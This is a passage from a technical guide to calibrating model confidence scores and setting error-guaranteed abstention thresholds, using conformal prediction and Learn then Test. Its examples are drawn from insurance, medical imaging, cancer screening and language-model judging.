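In both methods, the deployer usually picks the constants that minimise *log loss* on the labelled cases. This loss is −ln(s) for a correct output with corrected score s and −ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. A mistake scored 0.99 has a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.7 for one scored 0.50. *Isotonic regression* is more flexible because it can fit any step function that never decreases as the raw score rises, but it needs more labels to place the steps reliably.

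Within one domain, neither correction reorders the cases (as long as a is positive), so the risk-coverage curve stays the same. But correcting each domain separately can change how cases from different domains rank against each other. For example, if a task A output's score rises from 0.85 to 0.96 and a task B output's score falls from 0.90 to 0.82, the task A output now ranks higher. When one team reviews both tasks, this reordering alone gives them a better list.

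### Multicalibration

Separate corrections assume that every case belongs to exactly one domain. But a claim file may be a scan of a German document, and the correction for scans may give a different score from the one for German files. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed *multicalibration* in 2018 for such overlapping groups. It requires one score to be approximately calibrated in every group on a chosen list.

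In the basic procedure, an analyst looks for a group and a range of scores where average score and accuracy differ by more than a set tolerance, then corrects those scores. If the model is right on only 82% of scanned files scored around 0.90, the analyst lowers those scores by 0.08. This may worsen calibration on German files, some of which are scans, so the analyst rechecks every group and repeats the correction until no gap exceeds the tolerance. The process ends because each correction lowers the average squared error by at least a fixed amount.

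Multicalibration guarantees nothing about unlisted groups, including unlisted overlaps between listed groups. Suppose a model's answers with a score of 0.90 are right 82% of the time on German scans and English digital files, and 98% of the time on German digital files and English scans. If all four kinds of file are equally common at that score, accuracy averages 90% on German files, English files, scans and digital files. Checking only these broader groups would show no error, although the score is off by eight percentage points for each of the four kinds of file.

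The label requirements differ greatly. The quantities below are rough guides and depend on how precise the scores have to be.

| Correction | What the labels determine | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature for everything | one number | tens, from the whole mix |
| One Platt correction for everything | two numbers | tens, including enough wrong outputs |
| Isotonic regression | the height and position of each step | hundreds or more |
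| One correction per domain | one or two numbers for each domain | tens in every domain |
| Multicalibration | repairs by group and range of scores | often hundreds in every group |

With 20 domains and 50 labels each, even fitting one temperature per domain takes 1,000 labels. For multicalibration, the smallest groups usually determine how many labels are needed, because a group that makes up 1% of a random sample of 10,000 contributes only 100 cases, spread over all the score ranges. Adding more large groups requires comparatively few extra labels, since each labelled case counts in every group it belongs to.

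### Carrying a correction to a new domain

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested how often reusing one domain's correction in another backfires. They asked language models to judge how correct another model's answers were, scoring each from 0 to 1. The answers came from eight domains, including school mathematics, general knowledge, code, summaries and several kinds of question answering, with 40 items in each. The researchers fitted each correction on 24 items from one domain and tested it on 24 items from another. With 13 judges and answers from two small models, this came to 1,176 transfers.

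The main comparison covers 448 transfers by eight small judges. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which correction produced a worse Brier score than the raw scores did.

| Correction | Labels behind it | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt, carried over | 24 from one other domain | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Temperature, carried over | 24 from one other domain | −0.147 | 0.13 |
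| Temperature, pooled | 168 from the seven other domains | −0.163 | 0.17 |
| Platt, new domain | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 0.12 |
| Temperature, new domain | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 0.09 |

The paper's headline comparison is between a harm rate of 0.09, for temperature scaling with 16 new labels, and 0.34, for a Platt correction carried over. These differ in both method and labels. With the method held fixed, new labels lowered the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12 for Platt scaling and from 0.13 to 0.09 for temperature scaling. The second difference is small relative to the uncertainty, with 95% intervals of 0.02 to 0.26 and 0 to 0.24. Switching from Platt scaling to the simpler temperature scaling, without new labels, lowered the harm rate about as much as collecting new labels for Platt scaling.

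Platt scaling performed poorly partly because 24 labels are too few for it. When nearly all the answers in the old domain were right, or nearly all were wrong, the fitted slope could fall to almost zero, as it did in a fifth of the fits. The correction then gave every case in the new domain a confidence close to the old domain's accuracy, whatever its raw score.

Even the best correction, the 16-label temperature, reduced the average Brier score only from 0.414 to about 0.243. Assigning every answer a confidence of 0.50 would have scored 0.250. Most of the improvement therefore came from reducing extreme overconfidence, which a deployer could have done without labels.

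Carried-over Platt corrections did more harm to better judges. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had better raw scores, and a carried-over correction made them worse in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model and the only large one in the audit, had a raw Brier score of 0.232. A carried-over correction worsened it by 0.052 on average, while one fitted on 16 new labels improved it by the same amount and did no harm in any of 56 transfers. This is only one judge, but it suggests that users of strong current models should be wary of carried-over corrections.

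Afrin and Shihab also examined the shortcut of trusting the correction when the model's accuracy is similar in the old and new domains. The size of the accuracy gap was only weakly correlated with the change in Brier score from a carried-over Platt correction. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 on answers from the second model.

Two domains can have the same overall accuracy even when the same score means different things in each. Suppose that in both domains, half of the cases score 0.25 and half score 0.75. In the old domain, both scores are calibrated, so overall accuracy is 50%. In the new domain, the model is right on 75% of the cases scored 0.25 and only 25% of those scored 0.75. Overall accuracy is still 50%, which matches the average score, but every score is off by 0.50.

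A large accuracy gap between domains proves miscalibration when the average corrected score does not change by the same amount. If accuracy drops from 90% to 75% and the average corrected score drops from 0.90 to 0.80, the calibration error in the new domain must be at least 0.05. The researchers turned this into a formal test that rejects a correction when the labels show that its error exceeds a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.10 and 1,024 labels from each domain, the test rejected only 13% of the corrections it should have. The Brier score of the raw scores on 16 cases from the new domain was a much better warning sign, and it predicted the corrected scores' performance for both sets of answers.

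Methods that used only unlabelled cases from the new domain did no better. One gave more weight to old cases that resembled the new ones, but the two domains' questions shared so little wording that the weights came out almost equal and the result matched plain Platt scaling. Another adjusted the scores for a presumed change in the share of correct answers, and made results worse in 49% of transfers. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled cases without further assumptions.

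A better Brier score did not always lead to better decisions. With a fixed threshold of 0.50, a Platt correction fitted on the other domains cut coverage from 74% to 37% and raised the expected loss of the decisions.

The audit is stronger evidence for fitting a simple correction on local labels than for any particular harm rate. None of the eight domains was specifically medical, legal or financial, and the answers came from models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each transfer had 24 test items, so each result is noisy. The judges also saw a reference answer, which a model scoring its own output in practice does not have. But across ten different splits of the items, the 16-label temperature was always the best method or tied for best, and its harm rate never exceeded 0.16.

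### How finely to divide domains

Dividing cases into more domains removes errors that cancel in the pool, but leaves fewer labels to estimate each domain's accuracy. The insurer's pooled figure of 90% is wrong by eight points for each task, a squared error of 0.0064. An estimate from n labelled cases of one task near that score has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true accuracy, which averages 0.0836/n over the two tasks. Separate estimates therefore have a lower expected squared error than a precisely known pooled figure once there are more than about 13 labels per task near that score. If the tasks' accuracies were 92% and 88%, this would take more than 224 labels per task.

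A deployer doesn't have to choose between the two estimates. *Partial pooling* combines them:

estimate = (n × domain accuracy + m × pooled accuracy) / (n + m),

where m is the break-even number of labels, 13 in the first example. A new task with 16 correct outputs out of 16 then gets an estimate of 95.5% instead of 100%. As the labels accumulate, the task's own record counts for more. The value of m itself has to come from several domains with plenty of labels, because two or three say little about how much domains usually differ.

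The deployer should divide inputs by features known before the output is used, such as document type, hospital site, language or the kind of question. The RMCB results suggest that "law" and "finance" are too broad. A division is worth trying where the model might fail for a different reason, such as on handwritten forms. Labels from a random sample can then show whether the signed gap differs. The deployer should confirm a promising division on fresh labels, because among 50 candidate groups a few will look badly calibrated by chance.

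A domain with no labels can start with a temperature fitted on several other domains. In the audit, this improved the average Brier score almost as much as 16 local labels did. It is a reasonable way to rank cases for review, but a weak basis for accepting them. Even 16 local labels are too few for that when errors are serious. In the partial-pooling example, 16 correct outputs out of 16 put the estimate above the required 94%, but a single mistake would lower it to 92% and reverse the decision for the whole group. Until more labels are available, it is safer to defer the entire domain, as the DERM option does for patients with the two darkest skin types.

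## Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A model that gets 16 out of 16 calibration cases right may still be wrong on 13% of future cases, because a model with that error rate would get all 16 right about one time in ten. Any threshold that looks good on a calibration set may do so partly by luck. Several methods account for this and give a mathematical guarantee that limits error. They limit different kinds of error, but in their basic form they all require future cases to resemble the calibration set.

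### Split conformal prediction

*Split conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. It belongs to a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models answering multiple-choice medical questions. One version, with 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, works as follows.

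1. **Score.** For each calibration question, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct answer from 1. The result, a *nonconformity score*, is high when the model gave the correct answer little probability.
2. **Quantile.** Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the tolerated share of misses. Here that is position 90. Suppose the score there is 0.85.
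3. **Prediction set.** For a new question, keep every answer with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives A 0.70, B 0.20, C 0.06 and D 0.04, the set is {A, B}.

The set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 90%. The proof relies on *exchangeability*, the assumption that calibration cases and future cases could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. The score of the new question's correct answer is then equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its sets contain more answers.

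This *set coverage* of 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. With 99 calibration cases, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The 90% also averages over easy and hard cases. Suppose 600 of 1,000 new cases get a one-answer set, and the deployer uses those answers without review. Set coverage of 90% allows 100 of the 1,000 sets to omit the correct answer. If all 100 are among the 600, almost 17% of the accepted answers are wrong.

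Set size can still serve as a rough measure of confidence, since larger sets generally went with lower accuracy in the tests by Machcha and colleagues. The models' own decisions to abstain were much less useful. GPT-4.1 mini deleted key details from some questions, and human annotators judged that 78% of the resulting questions called for abstention. When a model abstained, the annotators agreed 71% of the time, which is no better than picking questions at random. Models abstained on only 13% of the questions that called for it. The sample was probably small, since these percentages fit 49 questions with seven abstentions.

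### Three promises

Set coverage is one of three promises that are easy to confuse.

| Promise | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Set coverage | P(answer in set) ≥ 1 − α | The right answer is usually somewhere in the set |
| Joint error rate | P(accepted and wrong) ≤ α | The model rarely both answers and errs |
| Selective risk | P(wrong, given accepted) ≤ α | The answers that the model gives are rarely wrong |

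Suppose a model answers 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 of them wrong. Its joint error rate is 5%, but its selective risk is 25%. The joint error rate equals coverage times selective risk, so a deployer can keep it low by having the model answer few questions, even if many of its answers are wrong.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) was an early attempt to give language models an abstention rule with a guaranteed error rate. Its method samples several responses to a question, has the model rate their similarity, and bounds the "hallucination rate". Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, point out that this bound applies to the joint error rate. They consider selective risk more useful because a user can already see whether the model has answered. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention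 in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, also target selective risk for systems that return one answer or abstain.

Selective risk is the better measure for most deployments, because nobody checks the accepted cases and the deployer needs to know how often those are wrong. A limit on selective risk also limits the joint error rate, since coverage can't exceed 100%, but a limit on the joint rate does not limit selective risk. The joint rate is more useful for budgeting, such as when an insurer needs to estimate the number of wrong payments per 1,000 claims.

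Guarantees also differ in how they account for an unlucky calibration set. A guarantee *in expectation* limits the average error over possible calibration sets, so some thresholds can have error rates above the target α. A *high-probability* guarantee limits how often that happens. With δ = 0.10, at most 10% of calibration sets produce a threshold whose true error rate is above α. A deployer who calibrates once and uses the threshold for a year should prefer the high-probability version.

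### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction from missed answers to other kinds of loss. For the joint error rate, their method picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where k is the number of calibration cases that are both accepted and wrong. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 5%, the threshold can let through up to 49 errors. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next case as an error, which is the worst possibility. The guarantee holds in expectation.

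The proof requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The joint error rate meets this condition, because a stricter threshold can only remove accepted errors. Selective risk does not meet it, since in the ten invented cases used earlier, a stricter threshold that cut coverage from 70% to 50% raised selective risk from 14% to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can rise in this way, the method can miss its target by almost the largest amount possible.

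Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, adapts the method to selective risk. The deployer picks the lowest threshold at which the measured error rate among accepted calibration cases is at most α. The true rate can be higher, and the size of the excess depends on how stable the threshold is. Let K be the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the ranking of cases when one case is left out, and let φ be coverage. The expected selective risk is then at most

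α + 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / ((n + 1) · φ).

(The printed version omits φ, but the derivation requires it.) With 999 calibration cases, a target of 5%, coverage of 40% and an average K of 2, the limit is about 6%. A score that ranks cases well keeps K small. The limit is only an estimate, because the deployer has to estimate the average K by recomputing it on random resamples of the same data.

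### Learn then Test

A high-probability guarantee for selective risk starts from an upper bound on the error rate at one threshold. Suppose the threshold accepts m calibration cases and k of them are wrong. The *Clopper-Pearson bound* is the error rate b at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors is exactly δ:

Σ C(m, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ, summed over j = 0, …, k,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. If the true error rate were higher than b, so few errors would be even less likely.

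This bound applies to one threshold chosen in advance. If a deployer tries many thresholds and keeps the best, that threshold is more likely to have looked good by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv addressed this in 2017 by using binary search and dividing δ among the steps. They sorted the labelled cases by score, tested the middle one as a threshold, moved up or down depending on the result, and repeated. For about 5,000 images this took 13 steps, each with one thirteenth of δ. They set δ at 0.001 and the target error rate at 1%. The resulting threshold had a bound of 0.99%, and its error rate on new images was below that bound.

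Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, described a way to test a list of thresholds without dividing δ at all:

1. Choose α, δ and a list of thresholds from strict to permissive, without looking at the calibration data.
2. Compute the Clopper-Pearson bound for the strictest threshold.
3. If the bound is at most α, go to the next threshold and repeat.
4. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, defer every case.

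The table applies this to 600 invented calibration cases, with α = 5% and δ = 10%.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Measured error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 3.2% | pass |
| 0.95 | 220 | 4 | 1.8% | 3.6% | pass |
| 0.90 | 320 | 9 | 2.8% | 4.4% | pass |
| 0.85 | 400 | 15 | 3.8% | 5.3% | fail, stop |
| 0.80 | 480 | 17 | 3.5% | 4.9% | not tested |

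The deployer uses 0.90, which gives coverage of 53%. The threshold of 0.80 would have passed on its own, but the deployer can't skip ahead to it after a failure. The procedure can select a threshold with a true error rate above 5% only if the first such threshold on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%. If the deployer could continue after a failure, every other such threshold would also have a chance to pass by luck.

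Dividing δ equally among the five thresholds would allow testing them in any order, but each would have to pass at 98% confidence instead of 90%. The lowest threshold to pass would be 0.95, and coverage would fall to 37%.

The list should start with a threshold that accepts enough cases to pass the test. A threshold that accepts only 20 cases fails the 5% test even with no errors, which ends the procedure. In an experiment on photographs with 5,000 calibration images and a target of 15%, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped all thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. A deployer can use an older batch of cases to choose the starting point.

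The guarantee limits the average error rate among accepted cases, while Chow's rule limits the risk of each one. In the table, the 80 cases between 0.85 and 0.90 contain six errors, or 7.5%. At the costs used earlier, accepting one of these cases costs 7.5 on average and deferring it costs 6. If more labels brought the bound at 0.85 below 5%, that threshold would satisfy the guarantee, but the organisation would still lose money by using it. The deployer should compute both thresholds and use the stricter one.

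### How many labelled cases a guarantee takes

When there are no errors among m accepted cases, the Clopper-Pearson formula simplifies to (1 − b)^m = δ. At 90% confidence (δ = 0.10), 45 accepted cases without an error support a claim of "below 5%", because 0.95^45 is just under 0.10. A claim of "below 1%" requires 230 cases without an error, and each error increases the number of cases needed for either claim.

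| Errors among accepted cases | Accepted cases needed for "below 5%" | Accepted cases needed for "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 230 |
| 1 | 77 | 388 |
| 2 | 105 | 531 |
| 5 | 184 | 926 |

Only accepted cases count towards these numbers. If the threshold accepts 40% of cases, the deployer needs about 113 labelled cases to get 45 accepted ones, and 575 to get 230. Raising the confidence from 90% to 95% increases the minimum number of error-free accepted cases only from 45 and 230 to 59 and 299. A stricter error target increases it far more. To support "below 0.1%" at 90% confidence, a deployer needs 2,302 accepted cases without an error.

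Testing only the minimum of 45 accepted cases is a poor plan because even a good model will often fail. A model with a true error rate of 1% has only a 64% chance of getting all 45 right. With 184 accepted cases and up to five errors allowed, the same model passes about 99% of the time.

Small categories reach this limit quickly. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) sets error limits for a language model that extracts medical terms from drug labels and radiology reports. One rare category had only 88 examples in the radiology test set. Even if all 88 were accepted and correct, they would only support the claim that the error rate is below 2.6%.

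The number of cases required also depends on the bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler alternative, adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) to the measured error rate. With no errors, it requires 461 accepted cases to support "below 5%" and more than 11,500 to support "below 1%". Its margin depends only on the number of cases, whereas the Clopper-Pearson bound is much tighter when errors are rare.

### Results for language models

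Dong and Shinnou compared the two bounds on seven open language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their score measured how much the meaning of ten sampled answers varied. They split each dataset in half at random 100 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. For Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions with a 5% target, Hoeffding's inequality never produced a threshold. The Clopper-Pearson bound produced one every time, and the model then answered 62% of the questions with an average error rate of 4.0%. With a 10% target, the model answered nearly every question, because its error rate without any threshold was already 8.8%.

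The results were worse where the target was barely achievable. For Vicuna-13B on common-sense questions, 86 of the 100 attempts at a 5% target produced no threshold. In the other 14, the average error rate was 5.5%. This need not contradict a 90% guarantee, which allows ten bad thresholds in 100 attempts and counts "no threshold" as a success. But if only 14 attempts produce a threshold, most of those thresholds could be bad. A deployer who keeps drawing new calibration sets until one yields a threshold therefore loses the guarantee. Trying several confidence scores on one calibration set also loses it, unless the deployer divides δ among them.

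The theorem in that paper divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds, but the printed algorithm uses the full δ for each. The paper justifies this by citing the fixed testing order in *Learn then Test*, yet the algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the most permissive threshold that passes. The paper's measured error rates are still informative, but a deployer who wants the stated guarantee should either divide δ or stop at the first failure.

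Xu and colleagues work in the opposite direction. The deployer first fixes the share of questions to answer, and the method then gives a lower bound on the accuracy of those answers. It follows from Bayes' rule:

P(correct, given accepted) = P(accepted, given correct) · P(correct) / P(accepted).

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a threshold that accepts half of them keeps 70% of the correct answers, accuracy among the accepted answers is 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 84%. The method uses a conformal quantile to bound the share of correct answers kept. However, it treats the overall accuracy measured on the calibration set as the true accuracy, so the result is less reliable than a Clopper-Pearson bound when there are few labels.

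The paper's main contribution is a better score, computed from how a model's internal layers change its representation of each word. On school mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.71 for the small model Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0.53 for a standard score based on word probabilities. Accuracy among accepted answers averaged only 75% over six datasets, though this was the highest of the methods compared.

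Some questions, such as those that rest on a false premise, have no answer and may need their own threshold. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses one score for whether the question is answerable and another for whether the model's answer is correct, with a separate error limit for each. The model answers only if both scores clear their thresholds. A threshold on answerability alone did little to prevent wrong answers. In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the upper bound on the rate of wrong answers stayed between 31% and 47%.

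All these limits apply to the average over accepted cases. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes how one threshold can keep the overall error rate below 10% while the rate for a group of hard questions is far higher. Separate thresholds by class or group are meant to prevent this.

### Conformal triage of head CT scans

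In 2024, researchers applied *Learn then Test* to head CT scans from Massachusetts General Hospital and called the procedure *conformal triage*. The hospital already had a model that estimated the probability of bleeding inside the skull for each slice of a scan and also detected other serious abnormalities, such as tumours. The researchers combined the slice probabilities into one score per scan and set two thresholds. Scans scoring above the upper threshold counted as abnormal, scans below the lower one counted as normal, and the model abstained on the rest.

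They set a separate target for each output. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of scans labelled abnormal that are abnormal, and the *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share labelled normal that are normal. Selective risk is therefore 1 − PPV among scans labelled abnormal and 1 − NPV among those labelled normal. For both guarantees to hold together with 90% confidence, each threshold has to pass at 95% confidence.

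A neuroradiologist had made the comparison rule by hand. It labelled a scan abnormal if at least three slices had a probability of 0.9 or more. Otherwise, it labelled the scan normal if no more than one slice was above 0.6, and abstained if more than one was. The rule performed very differently on the researchers' two sets of consecutive scans.

| | Smaller set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 827 | 9,122 |
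| Source of labels | a neuroradiologist with over 30 years' experience examined each scan | a program read the radiology reports, and a neuroradiologist checked its results |
| Hand-made rule: PPV | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Hand-made rule: NPV | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Hand-made rule: abstention | 17% | 14% |
| Conformal triage: PPV target | met | met |
| Conformal triage: NPV target | missed | met |

The researchers used 3,000 scans from the larger set for calibration and tested the thresholds on the remaining scans and on the smaller set. With targets of 90% for PPV and 95% for NPV, the model abstained on 14% of the test scans from the larger set. A single cut-off with no abstention and the same NPV would have had a PPV of 55%. Conformal triage reduced false positives from 233 to 8, or from 45% of the scans labelled abnormal to 5%.

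That reduction is less impressive than it looks, because the percentages imply that the number of scans labelled abnormal fell from about 520 to about 160, and the number of real abnormalities among them from roughly 285 to 150. Conformal triage either sent the rest to a radiologist as uncertain or labelled them normal. The hand-made rule is a fairer comparison because it also abstained on 14% of the larger set. Compared with that rule, conformal triage raised PPV from 70% to about 95%, with a similar NPV.

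The missed NPV target on the smaller set is the most important result for anyone who wants to release normal scans without review. The researchers attributed it to the labels. The expert who examined the smaller set was less likely to miss an abnormality, so the calibration set contained more scans labelled normal. If the original radiologist and the model both missed a small bleed, the calibration set counted the model as correct. The guarantee limits how often the model disagrees with the labels, so its reliability depends on theirs. More calibration cases with the same mistakes would have tightened the bound without making it more accurate.

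Deployers can run a similar procedure with MAPIE, an open-source Python library. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention* sets two thresholds for a model that judges whether answers contain unsupported claims. The example uses simulated scores, with targets of 80% for PPV and 85% for NPV. With thresholds chosen by their measured results, the judge never abstained and had a PPV of 81.6% on new data. With the guaranteed thresholds, it abstained on 7.7% of answers and had a PPV of 88.0%. Both approaches met the targets in this run, but the extra abstentions protect against a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance.

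### Acting on some patients and deferring the rest

*Act or Defer* (Zitnik Lab, Harvard, 2026) presents StratCP, a method for deciding when to act on the predictions of large medical models that read retinal photographs or slides of tumour tissue. StratCP compares the model's score for each patient with those of labelled calibration patients. It then selects a group for immediate action, keeping the expected share of wrong predictions in that group within a set limit, such as 5%. The other patients are referred for further testing or to an expert, each with a prediction set, which is a short list of possible diagnoses.

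Ordinary conformal sets would be unreliable for the deferred patients, because those patients are harder to diagnose than the average calibration patient. StratCP therefore also applies its selection rule to the calibration patients and computes the sets only from those it would have deferred. Set coverage then holds among deferred patients. An optional step uses clinical guidelines to put related diagnoses, such as neighbouring stages of diabetic eye disease, in the same set so that it is more useful to the doctor.

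The Zitnik Lab tested StratCP with a 5% limit on errors among the predictions it selected. For IDH mutation, a genetic change used to classify brain tumours, 4.6% of the selected predictions were wrong. Standard conformal prediction was wrong for 9.6% of the patients it selected, which confirms that set coverage does not limit errors among the cases a hospital acts on. For 39 eye conditions, both methods stayed within the limit, but StratCP selected more patients, an average of 119.2 compared with 97.5. In a third test, identifying brain tumour patients who would survive at least 18 months, the prediction was right for 95.4% of the patients StratCP selected, compared with 77.7% when the researchers used the model's top prediction.

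StratCP limits the *false discovery rate*, which is the share of wrong predictions among the selected patients, averaged over many repetitions. A batch with no selected patients counts as zero. Because the limit applies to the average, a single batch can exceed it. In the survival test, StratCP selected about 37 patients on average, and two wrong predictions in a group of that size would exceed 5%.

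## Guarantees for each class and each domain

If 8 in 1,000 screening examinations contain a cancer, software that cleared all of them without a human reading would be wrong on only 0.8%. It would satisfy a guaranteed limit of 1% on selective risk but miss every cancer. A pooled guarantee, which averages over all cases, can hold while the model fails on the cases that matter most. Deployers can instead ask for a separate guarantee for each class (cancer or no cancer) or each domain, but this requires far more labelled cases.

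### What a pooled guarantee promises for rare events

Conformal prediction sets have the same weakness. Call the outcome that the deployer wants to catch, such as a disease or a fraud, the *event*, and let π be its prevalence. Set coverage over all cases is a weighted average of set coverage among events and among the other cases, so a pooled guarantee with a tolerated share of misses α means that

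π · C_event + (1 − π) · C_other ≥ 1 − α.

In the worst case, every miss falls on an event and C_other equals 1. Rearranging then gives

C_event ≥ 1 − α/π.

With a prevalence of π = 0.228 and α = 0.10, the bound is 0.56, so sets with a 90% guarantee can still omit the event for up to 44% of the people who have it. When the prevalence is no higher than α, the bound is zero, and the sets could omit the event for everyone who has it. At 8 cancers per 1,000 screens, a pooled method would need α = 0.0008 to ensure that the sets include cancer in at least 90% of the cases where it is present.

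Real classifiers can come close to this worst case. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested pooled and separate thresholds on 15 datasets, including loan defaults, card fraud and hospital admissions. With pooled thresholds, set coverage for the rarer class was below 1% at worst. Separate thresholds raised that class's coverage by 61.7 percentage points on average. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) found that the shortfall grew with rarity on three sets of chemical compounds. With a 90% target, pooled set coverage of the rarer class was 89% where the two classes were nearly balanced, but about 65% and 39% on the two less balanced sets.

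Coverage can also differ between classes because some are harder to recognise. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) measured set coverage of 89.8% over a large collection of photographs, but 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos.

### Separate thresholds and their price in labels

*Mondrian* conformal prediction divides the calibration set into groups that don't overlap and runs the ordinary procedure in each. If the groups are domains, such as hospitals, each hospital gets its own threshold. If the examples are grouped by correct answer instead, the thresholds are called *classwise*.

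In cancer screening, the classwise threshold for "cancer" comes only from calibration examinations that contain one. With nine of them and α = 0.10, the conformal quantile is the score in position 10 × 0.9 = 9, the last one. The software can leave "cancer" out of a prediction set only if the examination looks less suspicious than all nine. With eight cancers, the position is 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth score, so the software has to put "cancer" in every set and can't release anyone. In general, a usable threshold requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples of the class.

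That minimum gives weak protection because the guarantee averages over calibration sets. With nine cancers, there is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that the threshold misses more than 20% of future cancers, twice the tolerated share. The table also gives the number of cancers needed for 90% confidence that the true miss rate is within the limit, when the software releases only examinations that score below every calibration cancer.

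| Tolerated misses (α) | Fewest cancers for any threshold | Screens at 8 cancers per 1,000 | Cancers for 90% confidence | Screens at 8 cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1,100 | 22 | 2,800 |
| 5% | 19 | 2,400 | 45 | 5,600 |
| 1% | 99 | 12,400 | 230 | 28,800 |

The screen numbers are averages, so a programme that wants a 90% chance of finding at least 99 cancers would need to plan for about 14,000 screens instead of 12,400. Setting a separate threshold for each hospital as well as each class multiplies the requirement. Five hospitals with 1% thresholds would need an average of about 62,000 screens between them.

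A classwise guarantee limits the share of cancers that the software releases. Selective risk is the share of released examinations that contain a cancer. If 1,000 examinations include about 8 cancers, and the software releases 600 examinations and one in ten of the cancers, its selective risk is 0.13%. A screening programme should limit the share of cancers released, because low prevalence keeps selective risk low even when the software releases a large share of the cancers.

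Classwise thresholds also send more cases to people. In *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, they restored coverage of the rarer class to 89.4% on the least balanced of the three compound datasets with a reported shortfall, but the average prediction set grew from 1.12 labels to 1.49. With two possible labels and no empty sets, the share of compounds left undecided would have risen from 12% to 49%. Singh and colleagues derive the break-even cost of a review by dividing the reduction in error costs per case, relative to a cost-based cut-off that never defers, by the share of cases deferred. If classwise thresholds save $3 per case in errors and defer 30% of cases, they pay off as long as a review costs less than $10. This version of the formula assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

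When there are many classes, Ding and colleagues reduce the need for labels by grouping classes with similar score distributions and computing one threshold per cluster. The guarantee then applies to the cluster, and to a single class only if the classes in its cluster actually have similar score distributions. Classes with too few labels to place in a cluster get the pooled threshold, so the method helps the rarest classes least. It doesn't help when there are only two classes, since combining them recreates the pooled threshold.

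### A lung-cancer audit

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, examined what happens when a hospital has very few events. They applied two models trained on one group of lung-cancer patients to another group, in which 28 of 123 (22.8%) had died within two years. One model used clinical data and the other used measurements from medical images. A patient whose prediction set contained only "survives" counted as released, and everyone else went to review, including patients flagged as likely to die.

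The researchers randomly split the 123 patients into three groups, 200 times. Each time, they used 31 patients to correct the scores for the new prevalence, 31 to set thresholds with α = 0.10, and 61 to test the result. The correction added a constant to the log-odds of every score so that the average score matched the observed death rate.

| Model | Thresholds | Share of patients sent to review | Share of deaths released |
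|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | pooled, no correction | 100% | 0% |
| Clinical | pooled, corrected | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Clinical | classwise | 95.6% | 1.7% |
| Imaging | pooled, no correction | 47.8% | 41.1% |
| Imaging | pooled, corrected | 47.8% | 41.0% |
| Imaging | classwise | 98.0% | 1.9% |

With the clinical model, the correction appeared to save more than half of the reviews, but set coverage among patients who died fell from 100% to 61%, close to the bound's floor of 56%. Overall set coverage fell just from 91.7% to 91.0%, so a deployer who checked only overall coverage and the workload would have approved the change. Of the released patients, 14.8% died, not far below the 22.8% in the whole group.

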